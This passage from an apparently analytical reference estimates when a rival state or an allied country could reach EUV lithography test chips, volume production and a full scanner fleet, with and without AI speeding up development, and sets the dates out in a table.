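A follower that built machines at half that rate would pass 100 in its seventh year of shipping. If its first products also came in the third year, the fleet would be complete four years later. So two years is a reasonable minimum for this step and four a reasonable central estimate.

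Mirror supply would probably limit a follower's pace. Zeiss, which makes ASML's mirrors, held up ASML once EUV was ready for production and orders exceeded capacity (van Gerven, *Zeiss dismisses bottleneck concerns*, 2026). A follower whose scanners were slower than ASML's would also need more scanners to match the same output.

### Earliest and central dates for three cases

The dates in this part are this reference's own estimates, counted from the end of 2026. They assume a programme that has steady funding and doesn't fail, though it may import resist and other supplies. The "earliest" date requires nearly everything to go well, and the "central" date is about as likely to be too early as too late.

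**A rival state** starts with a prototype like the one in Shenzhen. It would need two to five years to print full fields, then about two more to make a working test chip, as the Albany college did. The test chip would therefore take four years at the earliest (2 + 2) and 5.5 in the central case (3.5 + 2). The stage estimates for volume production add up to nine years if everything goes fast and 21 if it goes slowly, with a midpoint of 15. The fleet takes another two or four years.

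**An ally with access to suppliers** would start without a prototype but could buy masks, resist and a light source. It would need four to six years to build a full-field machine and perhaps one more to make a test chip, since Intel was ready to print test wafers within months of installing its first High-NA scanner. Reaching volume production would take seven to eleven years in total. No ally is known to have begun, and each year of delay would push volume production back a year.

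**Either one with strong AI** could do part of the work much faster. Here strong AI means AI that speeds up 60 percent of the project tenfold from the beginning of 2027 and leaves the rest unchanged:

0.4 + 0.6/10 = 0.46

The development times therefore fall to 46 percent of their original length. Building the fleet still takes two or four years, because more of that work is physical. For the ally, the formula gives 3.2 years to volume production at the earliest. A new scanner takes about a year to assemble, install and test on finished chips, and 3.2 years would leave time for just three versions, so the table uses four years.

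The numbers in brackets are years from the end of 2026.

| Case | First chip, earliest | First chip, central | Volume production, earliest | Volume production, central | Fleet, earliest | Fleet, central |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state | 2030 (4) | 2032 (5.5) | 2035 (9) | 2041 (15) | 2037 (11) | 2045 (19) |
| Ally with suppliers | 2031 (5) | 2032 (6) | 2033 (7) | 2035 (9) | 2035 (9) | 2039 (13) |
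| Rival with strong AI | 2028 (1.8) | 2029 (2.5) | 2031 (4.1) | 2033 (6.9) | 2033 (6.1) | 2037 (10.9) |
| Ally with strong AI | 2029 (2.3) | 2029 (2.8) | 2030 (4) | 2031 (4.1) | 2032 (6) | 2035 (8.1) |

The central estimate for the rival's volume production is 2041, the same as Rohmund's and three years later than the midpoint of the product method. The similarity of these dates only weakly supports the estimate, because all of them rely on ASML's history. The earliest date, 2035, would require the rival to go from its present prototype to production slightly faster than ASML and Zeiss took High NA from their 2016 agreement to its first product.

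A rival might be further along than the public knows. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department told ASML it had suspicions about where one of the company's EUV scanners had ended up. If that scanner is in China, engineers there could measure real EUV mirrors and compare their own with them. That might bring the first chip forward by a year or two, but it would help volume production much less, since one scanner contains only one set of mirrors.

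The AI cases are the least certain. If AI could speed up only 30 percent of the work, the rival's central date for volume production would be 2037 instead of 2033. Each year without strong AI adds about half a year to the total. If strong AI became available only at the end of 2030, the central date would move from 2033 to early 2036. If AI also sped up the physical work, volume production could come before even the earliest dates in the table.
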